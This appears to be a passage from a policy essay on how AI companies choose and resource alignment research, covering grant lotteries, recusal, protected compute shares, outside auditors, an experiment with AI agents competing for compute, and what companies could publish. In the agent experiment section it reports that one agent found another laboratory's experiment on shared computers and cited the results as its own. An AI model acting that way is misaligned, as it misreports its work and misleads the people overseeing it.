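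A lottery doesn't pick better projects than a careful ranking would. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that a funder who trusts a full probability model of its reviews can always do at least as well without randomizing. They defend lotteries for funders without such a model, and alignment funders surely lack one. They also criticise the most common lottery design, which gives every proposal above a threshold the same chance and so can pass over one that is clearly stronger than the winner.

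The practical arguments for a lottery are that it saves time and reduces bias. Funders quoted in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) expect panels to spend less time arguing over near-ties. The British Academy reports in its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2025) that a lottery for its smallest grants brought more diverse applicants and winners. It is too early to say how the lottery affected research quality, and the academy has extended the trial to 2028 to study longer-term research outcomes.

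In alignment research, a lottery suits small, harmless projects that evaluators disagree about. It doesn't help a novel agenda that they all scored well below the funding line, and funders should not use one for research that could help an attacker. A lottery saves no time if the panel spends as long deciding which projects can enter as it used to spend choosing the winners.

### Recusal

Swiss panel members don't score a proposal if they have a conflict of interest. In a small committee, this rule can change the share of voters who must agree. Suppose a three-member committee needs two approvals to fund a proposal, and the manager whose product would be delayed withdraws. If two approvals are still required, both remaining members must vote yes, and a good agenda's chance of approval falls to 49%, from 57% with the hostile manager voting. Adding a substitute with no stake raises it to 78%.

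Recusal without a substitute stops favouritism, but a substitute gives the proposal a better chance. A weak agenda that one member invented passes 43% of the time if that member votes, 9% if they leave and aren't replaced, and 22% if a substitute votes instead. The director should therefore appoint substitutes in advance. Sponsors who can approve projects alone need the strictest recusal rule, because Malenko and colleagues found that the one-champion rule loses its advantage when members have strong private interests. Working in an applicant's field shouldn't count as a conflict by itself. If the same two people end up deciding most proposals on a subject, recusal is going wrong.

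### A protected share of computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Promising safety a constant share before anyone knew which safety methods would work had little downside, unless the safety work also made models more capable. In the main version, moving chips from customers to safety early cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Where the starting risk was 25%, it fell to 14%. These numbers depend on how effectively computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured. The model also treats safety research as a single activity, so it supports protecting a total share for safety but doesn't show how to divide that share among agendas.

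A developer that protects a share of its computing power for safety needs to define what the share is measured against and what counts towards it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. That figure is a share of research computing, not of all the company's chips, and one week may be unusual. At OpenAI, a new system for monitoring risky work adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that the company had shifted computing power to both alignment research and monitoring. Monitoring may be well worth the computing power it uses, but if it counts towards the protected share, that share can grow without alignment research getting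 any of the increase.

The promise should therefore state the unit, the total it is a share of, the period, whether monitoring counts, and who may borrow the chips. The protection has failed if the chips are repeatedly lent to a launch "temporarily", or if they sit idle because the team has no staff or models to use them.

### Outside reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The White House Accord that six companies signed that month calls for outside assessments of safety practices, with the results going to an independent board committee. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that both commitments are voluntary. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI,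 called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

These reviewers examine models and safeguards. To check how a company chooses research, they would also need its rejected proposals. An auditor could rescore a mix of funded and rejected proposals without knowing which were which. In the example, even if the committee had followed every rule, an equally accurate auditor would approve 31% of the proposals it had rejected and only 41% of those it had funded, so the results would need careful interpretation.

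Disagreement between an auditor and a committee is therefore not a sign of misconduct by itself, but it would be if they agreed about most proposals and diverged on those that would delay a product. The audit has failed if the company picks the sample, or if the public learns the findings only through the company's report.

### Funding rules for AI agents

In *A Society of Researchers* (October 2026), Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone of Transformer Lab describe an artificial research community they have built and run, in which a few hundred AI agents compete for computing power. A human "mayor" issues a call with a subject, a budget and a deadline. Each agent either writes a proposal or declines in a document that argues against doing the work, and the system keeps both kinds of document. Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another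 whether the work is worth the resources, and the third whether the risk is worth taking. The winners direct teams of about a hundred agents, which brings the population to some ten thousand. If the judges can see agents' reputations, the design adds a lottery for proposals near the funding line so that early winners don't take everything.

The agents filed about 150 proposals and won a few dozen grants. One team, asked to improve the initial training of language models, reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Other teams tested the claim and did not all agree. Nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers, and Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with a central planner or an unorganised swarm of agents given the same resources. The result is therefore not evidence that the funding rules work, and it concerns capability research, not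 alignment research.

The experience is still useful for finding faults in a procedure. One small call drew almost a hundred proposals because the agents can write them with almost no effort, and a company whose researchers draft proposals with AI could have the same problem. The judge of boldness scored proposals about twelve points lower than the other two judges did, on a 100-point scale. If that judge took twelve points off every proposal, the ranking wouldn't change, but a fixed pass mark would become much harder to reach. One agent found a different laboratory's experiment on the shared computers and cited the results as its own. The funding rules didn't cover those computers, just as a director's list can leave out the security staff.

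The practice of recording refusals is worth copying. A company could ask experts who decline to bid for a project why they declined, and learn of objections that reviewing the submitted proposals would not reveal.

The experiment may not predict how people would behave under the same rules, because the agents have no salary, career or manager to please, and language models share more errors than people do. Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulations of human committees also left out strategic behaviour and discussion. A simulation can show that a rule fails even when everyone is honest, but not that it will work when people have something to lose. The results will apply best to companies that give alignment research to AI agents, because they would be using the kind of institution that the experiment tested.

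### What a company could publish

A short annual statement would let outsiders check most of this without seeing a single proposal.

| What to publish | What outsiders could check | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| The roles that can approve or refuse staff, chips, models and publication | Whether one refusal can stop an agenda | Reviewers' names |
| The approval rule and whose objective counts | Whether the rule suits the stated aim | Discussion of particular proposals |
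| Proposals received, screened out and funded, by broad agenda | Whether one kind of work rarely gets through | Titles and authors of rejected proposals |
| Each broad agenda's share of staff and computing power, with definitions | Whether the company kept its promises | Total computing power and details of unreleased models |
| Agendas ended, with the reason | Whether the research failed or lost its resources | Results that would help an attacker |

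The last row would have changed the detector's record from "funded and failed" to "ended after ten months without the training checkpoints it needed." Other researchers would then have had a reason to try the idea again instead of avoiding it.

Computing power is the hardest item to verify. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours and purpose of every job, and publish the share of computing power that goes to each purpose. The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in capability research. They concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but think the error could be about 6% with stronger auditing. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, it is at least as large as the share Anthropic estimated for safety, so an outsider could confirm a big shift away from capability research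 but not a small cut to interpretability. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want governments and the public to see more of how companies automate AI research, which would provide some of the same information.

Companies have good reasons to withhold the rest. A rejected proposal may describe an unreleased model or a working attack. If every refusal becomes public, researchers may stop submitting risky ideas and reviewers may stop writing frank opinions. In a team of six, even anonymous figures can identify people. Publishing plans for next year's chips would help competitors and might worry lawyers, since the Center for AI Safety reports a lawsuit that accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow their products.

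Using broad categories and delaying publication by a year would address many of these objections. To address the rest, the company could open the full file to an auditor bound by confidentiality. She would choose her own sample and publish only whether the annual statement matched it.
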